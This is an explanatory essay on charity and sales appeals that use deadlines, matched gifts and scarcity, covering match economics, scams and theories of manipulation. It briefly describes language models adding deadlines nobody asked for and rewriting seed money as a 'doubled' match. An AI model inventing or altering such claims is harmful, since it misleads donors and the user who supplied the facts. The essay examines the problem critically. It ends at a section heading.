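# AI-written appeals that use deadlines, matched gifts and scarcity

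## What deadline, match and scarcity appeals are

A solicitation is a message that asks its reader to give money or do something else that takes time or effort. Charities, shops, political campaigns and fraudsters all send solicitations, and all want the reader to act now rather than later. Three devices serve that purpose. A deadline appeal tells the reader that an offer or a need ends at a stated time. A match is a third party's promise to add money for each gift that other people make, usually up to a limit. A scarcity appeal tells the reader that something, such as stock, places on a course or match money, is running out. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now write such messages on request and sometimes add these devices unasked.

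The Big Give, a UK charity that runs match-funded campaigns online, raised over £30 million for 1,745 charities in the first two days of its 2026 Christmas campaign, which had £28 million in match funding (Lake, 2026, *Big Give Christmas Challenge raises £30 million in two days*).

Consider an email that an imaginary charity sends to its supporters in the last week of December:

> Give by midnight on 31 December and your gift is doubled. Only £8,000 of our £50,000 match fund is left.

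Some real appeals combine a matched gift with a deadline or a limited fund. *PayPal pledges £1 million Giving Tuesday match funding for UK charities* (Lake, 2026) reported that the payments company PayPal offered to match gifts to UK charities from 1 December 2026 until 11:59:59 pm on 31 December, or until its £1 million ran out. The American animal charity Rise for Animals, in *Giving Tuesday 2026* (2026), promised to match every dollar up to $10,000, "while funds last".

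### The three claims in the email

The deadline is true if a gift that arrives at one minute past midnight gets no match. Normally that means the charity and the matching donor have agreed on an end date and intend to keep to it. The deadline is false if the charity would still match gifts on 2 January, or if the writer made the date up. A true deadline can still mislead. The charity may have chosen the date only to hurry people, and may have a second match ready to open on 3 January. A supporter who skipped checking the charity's accounts to meet the deadline then gained nothing by rushing. Some readers will also think the date reflects when the money is needed, although whatever the charity pays for probably costs the same on New Year's Day.

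"Your gift is doubled" is true, on the plainest reading, only if someone has promised to pay £1 for every £1 that supporters give, the fund still has money in it when the gift arrives, and the gift meets the conditions of the match. Those conditions can be narrow. For the Big Give's 2025 Christmas campaign, the charity Chapter One (2025) told supporters that gifts would be matched only if made through the Big Give's website, not through the charity's own site.

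The harder case is a matching donor who would have given the full £50,000 whatever anyone else did. A supporter's £20 then leaves the charity £20 better off, not £40. Such a match is not counterfactual, because the charity would have received the matching money without the supporter's gift.

A charity can easily advertise a match without literally lying, even if the matching donor would have given the money anyway. In its 2011 post *Why you shouldn’t let “donation matching” affect your giving*, the American charity evaluator GiveWell said it knew of donors who already planned six-figure gifts to the charities it recommended and would almost certainly have agreed to call those gifts "matches". GiveWell didn't ask them to because it would have felt dishonest, but it guessed that such "illusory" matching was the norm elsewhere. The post also acknowledges that some matches have real conditions.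 A funder may commit to giving only if others give, in order to steer those donors' money towards a cause the funder favours. Or a funder may agree to complete a budget once the charity has raised the rest, in which case no individual pound brings in another until the charity reaches that total.

In *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, the economists Karlan and List (2007) use "seed money" for money that a donor commits regardless of what others do, and "matching gift" for a conditional commitment. In those terms, an illusory match is seed money described as a match. People disagree about whether that description is false or only misleading. In a 2020 post, GiveWell took the strict line that claims to double a donor's impact are true only if the matching donor would not otherwise have given. But someone who takes "doubled" to mean only that one pound is released for each pound received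 will say that the email is accurate.

One practical test is whether the charity keeps the unclaimed £8,000 on 1 January. If it does, the match was not counterfactual for that part of the fund. When GiveWell planned its own matches in 2020, it meant to accept only as much as other supporters' gifts had matched, which could mean returning the rest. The test isn't conclusive, because a donor who takes back £8,000 in January can still give it to the same charity in February.

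Mixed arrangements are harder still to classify. In the "pledge model" that Big Give uses for its Christmas campaign, a charity collects promises from its own major donors worth a quarter of its target, and an outside funder adds another quarter. Gifts from the public during the campaign week unlock both, so the match has a real condition. But a supporter still can't tell what those major donors would have given in a year without a campaign, and they may well have been regular givers.

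The third claim is true if £42,000 of the fund has already gone to match other people's gifts and £8,000 remains when the supporter reads the email. It is false if the writer invented the figure, or if the fund is really £80,000 and the charity is showing supporters only part of it. It misleads if the figure was correct on the morning of sending but the supporter opens the email three days later, or if the matching donor has privately agreed to top the fund up. The word "only" also suggests scarcity, but £8,000 would match 200 gifts of £40, which for a small charity might be more than it will receive before the deadline. If the match is illusory, the charity will get the money in any case, so the shrinking balance doesn't affect how much it receives from the fund.

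One claim can also make another false. If the last £8,000 of match money is used up by 9pm, a supporter who gives at 11pm has met the deadline but gets no match, so the email's first sentence is false for that person. PayPal's terms dealt with this by ending the offer at the deadline or at the cap, whichever came first. Chapter One told supporters that any match money available when they began a donation would stay reserved for them for 30 minutes.

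A scarcity line sometimes gives supporters information they need. Lake advised charities promoting the PayPal offer to say plainly that the match had a limit for each donor and ran only while funds lasted. Leaving that out would make the offer look better than it was, and *Behaviour when fundraising*, a chapter of the UK Fundraising Regulator's code for charities, lists leaving out information as a way of misleading donors. A rule against ever mentioning that money was running out would therefore sometimes make appeals less honest.

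### Match ratio, cap and the price of giving

A match ratio and a cap describe most matches. The ratio is the amount the matching donor adds for each unit given. At 1:1, a £20 gift brings in another £20, and at 3:1 it brings in another £60. The cap is the most the matching donor will pay, which is £50,000 in the email. Some offers have several caps. PayPal's had caps of £1 million overall, £10,000 per charity and £250 per donor.

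From the ratio follows the price of giving, which is what a donor pays for the charity to receive one more unit of money. Write m for the amount added per unit given. A gift of £1 then delivers £(1+m), so delivering £1 costs the donor

1/(1+m).

With no match, m is 0 and the price is £1. At 1:1 the price is 1/2, or 50p, and at 3:1 it is 1/4, or 25p. Karlan and List used the same calculation for an experiment with American donors. Their letters offered matches of 1:1, 2:1 and 3:1, which lowered the price of giving the charity a dollar from $1.00 to $0.50, $0.33 and $0.25. An economist would therefore describe the email as a half-price sale, except that the saving goes to the charity instead of the donor.

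The formula applies only when the gift fits under the cap. If a supporter answers the email with £10,000, the fund can match only £8,000, so the supporter pays full price for the last £2,000. The charity receives £18,000, at an average price of about 56p for each pound delivered. Under PayPal's limit for each donor, a £400 gift would bring in £250 of match money, at an average price of about 62p.

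The formula also assumes that the match is counterfactual. If the match money would be given anyway, the price is £1 at every ratio, because the donor's pound adds only £1. If the donor is unsure and p is the probability that the match is counterfactual, £1 adds an expected £(1+pm), and the price becomes 1/(1+pm). At even odds, a 1:1 match costs the donor about 67p per expected pound. Karlan and List point out that donors may see a match as a "marketing trick", thinking that the matching donor will pay whatever happens or will never pay, and that such donors would have no reason to respond to the ratio.

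### The same words from a scammer

A fraudster with a charity's copied logo and a bank account could email the same two sentences unchanged, and would have good reason to, because supporters expect such appeals in the last week of December.

Legitimate charities and scammers also send appeals at the same times of year. On the eve of Giving Tuesday, an annual day of charity appeals, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, wrote that legitimate charities were counting on people's support while scammers were looking to steal from generous donors (*How to avoid charity scams when donating this Giving Tuesday*, 2026). In a holiday warning, New York officials told residents to look out for copycat charities and for appeals that press them to pay right away, according to *New York warns donors about holiday charity scams* (2026) on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com.

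That is sensible advice for a donor, who loses little by waiting an hour and checking a charity's registration. It works badly as a way of sorting texts, because real appeals also encourage people to give quickly. PayPal's real offer rewarded people for giving early, and the Rise for Animals page included a cap and a warning that funds might run out. Telling an honest email from a fraudulent one requires knowing who controls the account, whether a matching donor has signed anything, and how much of the fund remains. Neither a filter nor a human reader can establish these facts from the text alone.

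### How a language model comes to write the email

Developers build a language model by training a program to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then training it further to follow instructions. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) notes that the leading models rely overwhelmingly on web pages collected by automated crawlers. It sorts a large sample of these pages into 24 formats. One is the product page, with its descriptions and promotions, and others cover short online advertisements and announcements from companies and non-profits. In the training collection that *FLUX* (2026) describes, product pages make up 14.36% even after filtering, almost as much as encyclopedia-style articles at 14.78%. Neither paper counts deadlines or matches, so the share of urgent appeals in training text is unknown, but a model trained on this much sales text has very probably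 learned how such appeals are worded.

When a user asks for a year-end appeal with a matched gift, the model follows the instruction and writes one in the usual style of such appeals. If the user mentions a match but no date, the model may add "by midnight on 31 December" because it is a natural way to complete the sentence, whether or not the match has an end date.

Usually the model cannot check these claims. A match consists of an agreement, a balance and a donor's intentions, and a model working from a typed request has access to none of these. A web search may find a campaign page, but the charity wrote that too, so it is hardly independent evidence. Asking the user whether the match is real gets only the user's word. The charity's donation records would show how much of the fund is left, but not whether the match is counterfactual. The charity itself may not know that. GiveWell planned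 to question its matching donors and examine their giving histories, but accepted that it could never be certain what they would have done otherwise.

### Three views

There are roughly three views of these appeals. Some people consider the devices legitimate incentives. They argue that a match lowers the price of giving, that a deadline or a remaining balance gives the reader information about an offer, and that a reader who acts on these is acting on reasons. Others think the devices manipulate even when every word is true, where manipulation means influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. A third group rules out only fabricated claims, meaning deadlines, matches or shortages that do not exist as stated, and leaves the rest to the sender's judgement. People in this group may also believe the devices are good incentives, or find them distasteful.

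All three camps would condemn the email if the match fund did not exist. They disagree about the email if all its claims are true. They also disagree if the "match" is only a £50,000 gift that a donor already planned to make. In that case, even those who object only to falsehood have to decide what "doubled" means.

Some of the disagreement is about how people behave. The questions include whether supporters respond to a match as they would to a lower price, whether the match brings in money that the charity would not otherwise have had, and whether a deadline helps people do what they already meant to do or hurries them into something they would have turned down. AI authorship adds the questions of whether appeals written by a model move people more than appeals written by a person, and how readily models write them for a shop, a charity or a scammer. The camps also disagree about whether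 the user who asked for the email, the company that built the model, or a regulator who later learns that there was no matching fund should answer for a claim that the model could not check.

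## The case that these appeals are legitimate incentives

Economists usually treat a match as a subsidy. In *Matching Schemes and Public Goods*, Epperson and Reif (2018) compare charities that double donations with supermarkets that offer two items for the price of one, and with parents who add a dollar for every dollar their child saves. In each case someone has changed what a person's money buys, and it would be odd for that person to ignore that.

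### What a £40 gift buys

Suppose a supporter cares about a charity's work but has other uses for her money, so she values each pound the charity receives at 60p of her own. Without a match, a £40 gift delivers £40, which is worth £24 to her, so she keeps her money. With a real 1:1 match, each pound the charity receives costs her 50p instead of £1. Her £40 now delivers £80, which is worth £48 to her, so by her own standards she comes out £8 ahead. She has learned something true from the email that bears on her decision, and has acted on it.

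The argument depends on the match being counterfactual, meaning that the charity would not get the matching money without her gift. If the charity would get it anyway, she has spent £40 on something she values at £24 because the appeal said her gift would be doubled. If she is unsure, giving makes sense to her only if she thinks the match is at least two-thirds likely to be counterfactual. Few appeals give readers any basis for estimating this, so anyone who defends matches as price cuts should also want charities to explain what happens to unclaimed matching money.

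A supporter can respond rationally to a lower price without giving more. If she wants the charity to receive £40, she can send £20 and let the match add the other £20. The outcome depends on the price elasticity, which is the percentage change in the total the charity receives for each 1% change in the price of giving. At an elasticity of −1, someone who would have given £40 without a match still gives £40, and the charity gets £80. At −0.5, the charity gets about £57, of which she pays about £28. Epperson and Reif report that most experiments found a higher total and no fall in donors' own gifts, but the price argument does not depend on that finding, because it defends the supporter's reasons for responding, whatever she decides to give.

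### People who mean to give and don't

The defence of deadlines starts from procrastination. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), describe a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. Asked in February, nearly everyone would choose the seven hours, but when 1 April arrives, most people put the work off. The economists call this tendency to give extra weight to whatever is happening now present bias. Ericson (2014), in *On the Interaction of Memory and Procrastination*, added forgetting to their model.

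A simple version needs four numbers:

- The benefit of giving. Our supporter would value having made her gift at £10, over and above the money it costs her. She gets this benefit later.
- The hassle. Finding her card and filling in the form costs her the equivalent of £4 on the day she does it.
- The discount. On any given day, she counts all later costs and benefits at 70% of their value.
- Forgetting. Each night there is a 5% chance that the appeal slips her mind for good.

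If she gives today, the gift is worth 0.7 × £10 − £4 = £3 to her. If she plans to give tomorrow, she discounts the hassle as well as the benefit, so the plan is worth 0.7 × (£10 − £4) = £4.20, or £3.99 after allowing for the risk of forgetting. She therefore decides to give tomorrow, and the next day she does the same sum and puts it off again. Ericson calls people who don't foresee this naive, and proves that when the hassle stays constant, a naive person who doesn't act at once will never act without a deadline. The donor here misses out on a gift that would be worth £6 to her if she weighed today and later equally.

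Suppose the chance to give ends at midnight three days after the email arrives. On the last day she can no longer plan to give tomorrow. Her choice is between £3 and nothing, so she gives if she still remembers. The probability that she remembers is 0.95³, or about 86%. With a deadline 30 days away, it is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

A year-end match is a weaker deadline because the charity will still accept her money on 1 January but won't double it. On the last day of the match, she compares £3 with the value of giving unmatched tomorrow. If an unmatched gift would be worth more than about £8.50 to her, she waits again. The deadline affects her only if she thinks the match adds at least about £1.50 of value. Damgaard and Gravert (2014), in *Now or never! The effect of deadlines on charitable giving*, faced this problem when they tested deadlines on a Danish charity's past donors. They promised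 an extra 10 kroner for every email recipient who gave before the deadline and 5 kroner for every text message recipient who did, and they paid it from research funds only for those gifts. They stated no maximum, partly so that donors wouldn't suspect the charity would get the money anyway.

In this example, a reminder without a deadline achieves nothing, because the supporter remembers the appeal and puts it off again. A reminder on the last day of a 30-day deadline is very useful, since it raises the 21% close to 100% if she reads it. Ericson finds that the best time to remind people with present bias can be much later than for people without it. An earlier experiment of his also suggests that people overrate their memories. Their choices implied that they expected at least a 75% chance of remembering to claim a delayed payment, but only about half claimed it. Of the emails in the series,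 this model best supports the "last chance" email on 31 December, which many people find the most irritating.

In the model, the deadline makes no difference to a person without present bias, who gives on the first day anyway, or to a person who values the gift at £3 and the hassle at £4, who never gives. The deadline therefore never extracts money from the unwilling, but this is partly because the model leaves out guilt and panic. A deadline can also exclude willing donors. If the supporter's only free evening is next week, she will miss a three-day deadline. *Deadlines, Procrastination, and Forgetting in Charitable Tasks* (Knowles, Servátka and colleagues, 2017) explains that a shorter deadline gets people to act before they forget but leaves fewer days on which acting is easy, so it can raise or lower the response. In experiments, Altmann, Traxler and Weinschenk (2017) found that tight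 deadlines made patients act sooner and more often, while Damgaard and Gravert found that the length of the deadline made no difference to how many people gave.

A larger difficulty is that this argument supports invented deadlines as well as honest ones. The supporter's calculation depends on what she believes, so an invented deadline would have the same 86% success rate and would leave her just as pleased to have given. Anyone using the argument to defend only honest deadlines has to add honesty as a separate requirement. Inventing deadlines also has a practical drawback. A supporter who saw last year's "final" deadline slip to 7 January will expect another extension and go back to planning to give tomorrow.

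### What a large gift tells a small donor

Someone about to give £50,000 can ask for a charity's accounts, interview its managers and hire an expert to assess its work. None of this is sensible for a £40 gift, but a small donor can learn from the large one. *The informational value of sequential fundraising* (Vesterlund, 2002) models this with two donors and a charity that is equally likely to be good or useless. The first donor can pay to find out which it is, and the second sees only the first donor's gift. The announcement alone proves nothing, because a useless charity would make one too, but the size of the gift can reveal what the first donor learned. Vesterlund quotes the chairman of the trustees of Johns Hopkins University, who said "fundamentally we are all followers" when explaining why the university asks donors for permission to announce their gifts.

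A lead donor also has a motive to mislead, because anyone who wants a charity's project to succeed gains when other people overrate it and give more. Andreoni (2006), in *Leadership Giving in Charitable Fund-Raising*, concludes that a gift of ordinary size is therefore weak evidence of a project's quality, and that only an exceptionally large one is credible, because giving that much to a mediocre project would cost the donor too much.

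The example email does badly by these standards. Vesterlund's signal requires small donors to know both how much the lead donor gave and who the donor is, but the email doesn't name the donor. Readers can't tell whether the £50,000 came from a careful foundation or a relative of the chairman. The name seems to matter in practice. Karlan and List (2020), in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations to Fund Public Goods?*, found that a 2:1 match from the Gates Foundation raised more than the same match from an anonymous donor. They think donors took the name as a sign of quality, but they couldn't rule out other explanations, such as donors being attracted to a famous name.

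This argument applies equally to money given without conditions. If a foundation examined the charity and gave it £50,000, donors can learn as much from its trust whether or not anyone else gives. A charity with an illusory match could therefore write "the foundation has given us £50,000" and drop the claim about doubling without losing any of the endorsement's benefit.

A match may even be a worse signal of a charity's quality than seed money. In *Informative fundraising*, Krasteva and Saboury (2021) try to explain why seed money often does better than matches in field experiments, although standard theory predicts the opposite. In a 2018 draft, they suppose that a lead donor may not check the charity's quality. Seed money has a drawback for the charity, because it tempts small donors to let the rich donor pay. A good charity is more willing to accept that drawback to set itself apart, and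 a poor charity that copies it risks being found out by a lead donor who does check. Small donors who understand this will take seed money as a good sign and a match as a bad one. The result doesn't hold if the lead donor is certain to know the charity's quality, because every charity in the model then prefers a match, and small donors can judge quality from the size of the lead donor's gift.

### Duties to the people the charity serves

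Fundraisers have a reason to press people to give, because somebody needs the money. In 2016 Rogare, a fundraising think tank then based at Plymouth University, published a theory called rights-balancing fundraising ethics (UK Fundraising, *Rogare presents new theory of fundraising ethics*, 2016). Its director, Ian MacQuillin, and a colleague, Adrian Sargeant, set the theory out at length in *Fundraising Ethics* (2018). They find that earlier writers judged an appeal by whether it protected public trust, put the donor's wishes first or made giving meaningful to the donor. These tests leave out the people the charity exists to help. Under the rights-balancing theory, fundraisers have a duty to ask for money on those people's behalf, and an appeal is ethical when it balances that duty against the donor's rights, including a right not to face undue pressure.

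The theory bears directly on deadlines. When the UK's Fundraising Regulator asked members of the public what counted as undue pressure, one answer was "a sense of overt urgency". MacQuillin and Sargeant reply that the public shouldn't be the only voice in deciding what is ethical, and that beneficiaries' interests should be weighed too. They think each of the older approaches would rule out making people feel guilty, whereas under their theory it may sometimes be acceptable, and in an emergency appeal perhaps even required. The same reasoning applies to urgency. If a charity avoids hurrying its donors after an earthquake, it spares them some discomfort but leaves the survivors worse off.

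The year-end email is a harder case. Its deadline comes from the calendar and the matching donor, and beneficiaries' needs don't become more acute when it arrives. Their interests weigh heavily only if the urgent version raises more than a calmer one would and the extra money is new. A gift that would have come in January anyway adds very little, and one that would have gone to another charity helps one group of beneficiaries but means less money for another.

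MacQuillin and Sargeant expect the balance to favour the donor on the vast majority of occasions, but they don't claim that raising money justifies any tactic. They leave how to weigh the two sides to further research. This is a serious gap, because two fundraisers could accept the theory and still disagree about whether a given deadline is acceptable. The theory also has competitors. A later review, *Normative fundraising ethics* (2022), identifies 14 ethical theories or lenses in the literature.

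In *Why focusing more on the public is good for fundraising*, Stephen Service, a former policy manager at the Fundraising Regulator, accuses the two of wanting to return to how things were before the scandals of 2015. One of these concerned Olive Cooke, a 92-year-old poppy seller who had probably received about 3,000 appeals in the year before she died. The coroner found no link between the appeals and her death, but her case shows a weakness in balancing duties one appeal at a time. Even if each charity had honestly judged that its beneficiaries' needs outweighed the small burden of one more letter, she would still have received about 3,000 appeals.

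### Writing help for small charities

Large charities have long been able to buy skill in writing appeals. Andreoni cites figures showing that the 25 largest American charities spent an average of more than $25 million each on fundraising in 1995. At a small hospice, the treasurer may write the Christmas appeal on a Sunday evening. If a donor has really offered to match gifts up to £8,000, and any unclaimed money goes back to the donor, a muddled email can waste the offer. A language model can help the treasurer put the amount, the closing date and the terms in the first two lines. If the clearer email brings in more gifts, which experiments would need to test, the beneficiaries gain from an offer that supporters might otherwise have missed.

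Such an appeal is a legitimate incentive only if the treasurer supplies the facts and the model doesn't change them. If the model changes "a donor has kindly given £50,000" to "your gift will be doubled", the draft presents seed money as a match that nobody offered. The treasurer, who asked for help with wording, may not notice that the meaning has changed.

The benefit to small charities may also shrink as others adopt the same tools. If every charity can produce a competent appeal in a minute, each will be tempted to send more appeals to much the same donors. Good writing will also be weaker evidence that a charity is well run. A £50,000 gift still costs a lead donor as much as before, so it can still be useful evidence for supporters, as long as they can confirm that the donor exists. The hospice could name its matching donor and ask them to publish the terms of the match independently.

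## The case that these appeals manipulate even when true

Suppose the hospice names its donor, publishes the terms and closes the match on the date it gave, so that every sentence in its appeal is now true. Many philosophers would say the appeal could still manipulate its readers, because people can use true statements to steer someone's judgement. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into three rough groups: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure that falls short of coercion.

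### Four accounts

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. The target is unaware of it, or can't easily become aware of it because the manipulator has undermined assumptions that are usually reliable. On this account, open incentives such as overtime pay are persuasion, so a genuine matched gift is too. When Uber drivers tried to log off, the company sent them messages such as "you're $10 away from making $330", which play on people's attachment to goals, even arbitrary ones. Susser and colleagues judged that this wasn't manipulation, because the pressure was neither hidden nor closely targeted. They would worry if Uber secretly timed the messages to drivers' bills.

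By the same reasoning, a supporter who reads "give by midnight" can see that the charity is hurrying her and can allow for that. The appeal would count as manipulation if she assumed that the matching donor set the date, when the charity chose it to hurry people without saying so.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, holds that beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. Manipulation, on his account, is an attempt to make someone's mental states fall short of these standards. A true deadline can have that effect, because a reader with twenty minutes left may think about the clock and hardly at all about whether the hospice is well run. Noggle judges the attempt by the influencer's own standards, so a fundraiser who sincerely thinks the alarm is justified isn't manipulating anyone, even if she is wrong.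 Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, use objective standards. In 2025 Noggle extended his account to pressure, which he thinks works by getting people to act against their own better judgement. A supporter who had decided that she couldn't afford another gift this month, and then gave at 11.50pm because of the countdown, would fit that description.

Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulators want someone to do something and don't care whether their method shows that person any reason to do it. Suppose a fundraiser sends half her list an email that mentions a midnight deadline and the other half one that doesn't, then keeps whichever raises more. The deadline may be real and useful to know about. But if she would have kept the line even if it had told supporters nothing relevant, she is manipulating them by this account. A colleague who wrote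 the same line because supporters needed the date would not be. Klenk intends his account to include open influence. In one of his examples, a marketing expert approaching 30 sees more and more advertisements for baby products, knows exactly why she is seeing them, and still begins to doubt her lack of plans for children.

Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. Reminding someone that a bill is due isn't manipulative by this definition, and a reminder that a match is about to close seems similar. But Sunstein also warns that sellers can draw attention to a real feature of a product so that it seems far more important than it is. He accepts that "sufficiently" is open-ended, and Susser and colleagues object that it makes the definition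 depend on a judgement about values. Whether a donor has enough time to deliberate presumably depends on the size of the gift, since three weeks' notice is plenty for £40 but twenty minutes is very little for £2,000.

Sunstein also counts open guilt trips as manipulation, which Susser and colleagues do not. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he said he had worked on his book for 15 years and didn't know how he, his two children and his two dogs would cope if people disliked it. He then told the interviewer that this was an act of manipulation.

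The four accounts can therefore give different answers about the same true sentence:

| What lies behind "give by midnight" | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Careless influence | Too little reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The matching donor set the date, and the fundraiser gives three weeks' notice so that supporters can plan | No | No | No | No |
| The date and notice are the same, but she mentions the deadline only because tests showed that it raises more | No | Only if she thinks it distorts supporters' judgement | Yes | No |
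| The matching donor set the date, but her only email arrives at 11.40pm with a countdown clock | No | Only if she thinks it distorts supporters' judgement | Depends on why she sent it | Yes, at least for a large gift |
| The charity chose the date to hurry people and lets them think the matching donor did | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

Most of these verdicts depend on who set the date and why the fundraiser mentioned it, and supporters usually can't see either. When a language model adds "by midnight" unasked, there may be no human motive behind it. Susser and colleagues think the influencer must intend to hide the influence, so the model's deadline wouldn't count as manipulation unless somebody knowingly used it to mislead. The Stanford article describes other positions. Some philosophers say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, and one option is to blame designers who took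 too little care to prevent it. Klenk's account covers the case most easily, because a treasurer who sends the draft without asking whether the date is useful information for supporters is careless in roughly his sense.

### A match that moves no extra money

A more concrete objection to matches is that many are probably illusory and so leave small donors with a false belief. Suppose a donor pledges £50,000 and supporters give £42,000 in total, including £40 from one woman. If the pledge is conditional, the donor pays £1 for each £1 that supporters give and keeps the rest. If it is unconditional, the charity gets the full £50,000 whatever she and the others give.

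| | Conditional pledge | Unconditional pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Charity's total with her £40 | £84,000 | £92,000 |
| Charity's total without it | £83,920 | £91,960 |
| Difference she makes | £80 | £40 |

The charity could send the same email in both cases. It receives £8,000 more from the unconditional pledge, because no money goes back to the donor. But that pledge gives the woman less reason to give, and the word "doubled" hides this from her.

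A conditional match can also fail to double her gift. If other supporters will give £60,000 with or without her, the fund will run out either way, and her £40 claims match money that someone else's gift would have claimed. This can happen even in a carefully run campaign. GiveWell (2019) offered people who heard its podcast advertisements a 1:1 match on their first gift, up to $1,000 each, from a fund of $100,000. It later reported that four donors had put up a total of $250,000 and that 740 new donors had used it all. Any one of the 740 brought in extra match money only if no other new donor would have claimed it instead.

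Some matches affect only part of what the matching donor gives. A commenter on GiveWell's 2011 post who regularly set up matches said they would have given the charities something regardless, but that successful matches had always led to a larger gift than planned. Luc Bovens discusses a related practice in *Behavioural public policies and charitable giving* (2018). Some organisations ask for money for a project that is already funded and pass the donations on to a new cause, and he asks whether this is truthful.

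In 2011 GiveWell advised donors to ignore matches, even genuine ones, when choosing a charity. It argued that a match may draw donors away from a better charity, and that responding to matches encourages large donors to attach conditions to gifts they would otherwise make freely. A commenter, Vipul Naik, replied that the matching donor pays in full for this influence, and that a match is like a supplier offering the charity 50% off. GiveWell accepted the comparison but thought the bad incentives might outweigh the short-term gain. On the question of manipulation, Naik has the stronger argument, because a genuine match gives the supporter a real reason to give, even if she would be wise to adopt a policy of ignoring such offers.

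Making the condition credible can be unpleasant. Another commenter, Guy Srinivasan, had contributed to a different organisation's matching fund and said he would spend any unmatched part of his money on partying. He admitted that this felt rather like extortion, and GiveWell agreed. In a comment on GiveWell's 2020 post, a reader suggested that a third party should hold the match money and send any unmatched part to another charity. Richard Y Chappell commented on the same post that a match can be "true" and still do no extra good if the matching donor would otherwise have given the money to an equally effective organisation. GiveWell replied that it preferred to avoid such cases but found them hard to identify.

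The blogger Jeff Kaufman thought GiveWell's checks were much better than the usual practice but still too weak. In *GiveWell Donation Matching*, he complained that GiveWell was essentially taking the matching donor's word about what would have happened otherwise.

### Process harm and outcome harm

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper reporting experiments on AI manipulation, distinguishes two kinds of harm. According to the paper, manipulation always causes process harm, because it fails to respect a person's ability to think a decision through. It causes outcome harm only if it changes what the person believes or does in a way that is bad for them.

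If a misleading match persuades a supporter to give £40 she can easily spare to an excellent hospice, she may suffer no outcome harm, but if she gives her rent money, she suffers both process and outcome harm. If she sees through the email and deletes it, Akbulut and colleagues would still count the attempt as a process harm, whereas Susser and colleagues say manipulation has occurred only if the attempt works. The distinction also matters in law because the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques applies only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

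The process matters morally because a manipulator uses the other person's judgement as a tool. The Stanford article quotes the philosopher Claudia Mills, who wrote that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason works as well as a good one. It also reports that few philosophers, if any, think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. A common view is that manipulation always counts against an action, though something else can outweigh it. An interrogator may be right to manipulate a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, but it would be better to get the answer without manipulation.

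A charity can usually announce the £50,000 gift without calling it a match. If that raises almost as much, the needs of the hospice's patients can't justify the misleading version. If it raises far less, the patients' interests become a serious argument for the misleading version, as the rights-balancing theory of fundraising would suggest, but the charity still has to weigh those interests against the wrong done to donors.

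It may also matter whether people have a duty to give. *Nudging Charitable Giving*, by Von Oldenburg-Ruehle, Engelen and Archer, examines when charities may infringe donors' autonomy by nudging them, or steering their choices without removing any options. It distinguishes strict duties, looser duties that leave people some choice about how to fulfil them, and good acts that go beyond duty. Most charitable giving is probably not a strict duty to one particular organisation. A supporter who owes something to people in need could give to a different charity in March, so her duty doesn't entitle the hospice to push her into giving tonight.

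Some philosophers deny that manipulation is always at least somewhat wrong. Sarah Buss argues that it leaves people to make their own choices and is often benign, for example in courtship. Klenk defines manipulation in morally neutral terms and suspects that it is often permissible, as when parents deal with young children. So a fundraiser who counts as a manipulator only under Klenk's definition, because she chose a true and useful deadline for its results, has not necessarily done anything wrong.

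### Convention, information and emotion

One reply is that donors understand matches as a convention. In *Participating in Donation Matching*, Kaufman describes a match as a way for people to show they care about something and invite others to join. He thinks most donors enjoy giving together and don't care about "counterfactual validity", or whether the money would have come anyway, though a charity should be honest if asked. If he is right about a particular reader, she has no false belief and nobody has hidden anything from her. That answers Noggle as well as Susser and colleagues, but not Klenk, who objects to the hidden-influence account because it implies that manipulation disappears as soon as the target sees through it.

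It is also unclear whether most donors understand the convention. In a comment on GiveWell's 2011 post, someone who worked at a non-profit radio station defended matches, saying that announcing one on air brought in more donations and that some listeners waited for one before giving. But the commenter added that donors would feel duped if the station dropped matches and explained why. Donors who already understood the convention would have no reason to feel that way, and Sunstein considers a justified sense of betrayal afterwards a common mark of manipulation. This is only one person's impression, but that person was arguing for matches. An appeal can also invite people to give together without using the word "doubled".

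A participant in the forum discussion of *GiveWell Donation Matching* defended matches, saying that they are an illusion to varying extents but that their benefits might often outweigh the harms. The participant thus largely concedes that matches persuade donors in a harmful way, and relies on good outcomes to excuse it.

Another reply is that a real deadline is relevant information. This works well against Sunstein's account, as his example of the unpaid bill suggests, and against Noggle's, as long as the email doesn't exaggerate the date's importance. Susser and colleagues need no such reply, because they don't object to an openly stated deadline. On Klenk's account, it still matters whether the fundraiser would have dropped the date if it had been irrelevant. But the reply fails if the match is illusory, because the deadline then doesn't affect what a supporter's gift achieves. An email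 that suggests otherwise misleads her even if the charity closes the "match" on time.

Finally, defenders of these appeals can point out that almost all persuasion uses emotion. This defeats any account that treats every non-rational influence as manipulation. The Stanford article mentions graphic warnings about texting while driving, and moral arguments that ask people to imagine being on the receiving end. Neither seems manipulative merely because it works through feeling. The point also counts against a strict reading of Sunstein, since people often have good reasons for reactions that involve no deliberation. It has little force against the other three accounts, which already allow for emotion. Noggle asks whether the feeling fits the facts, and Klenk asks whether the sender cares about showing people a reason to act. A photograph of a flooded hospice ward can meet both tests in the week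 of the flood, but would probably fail them three years after the repairs.

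## The case for drawing the line at false claims

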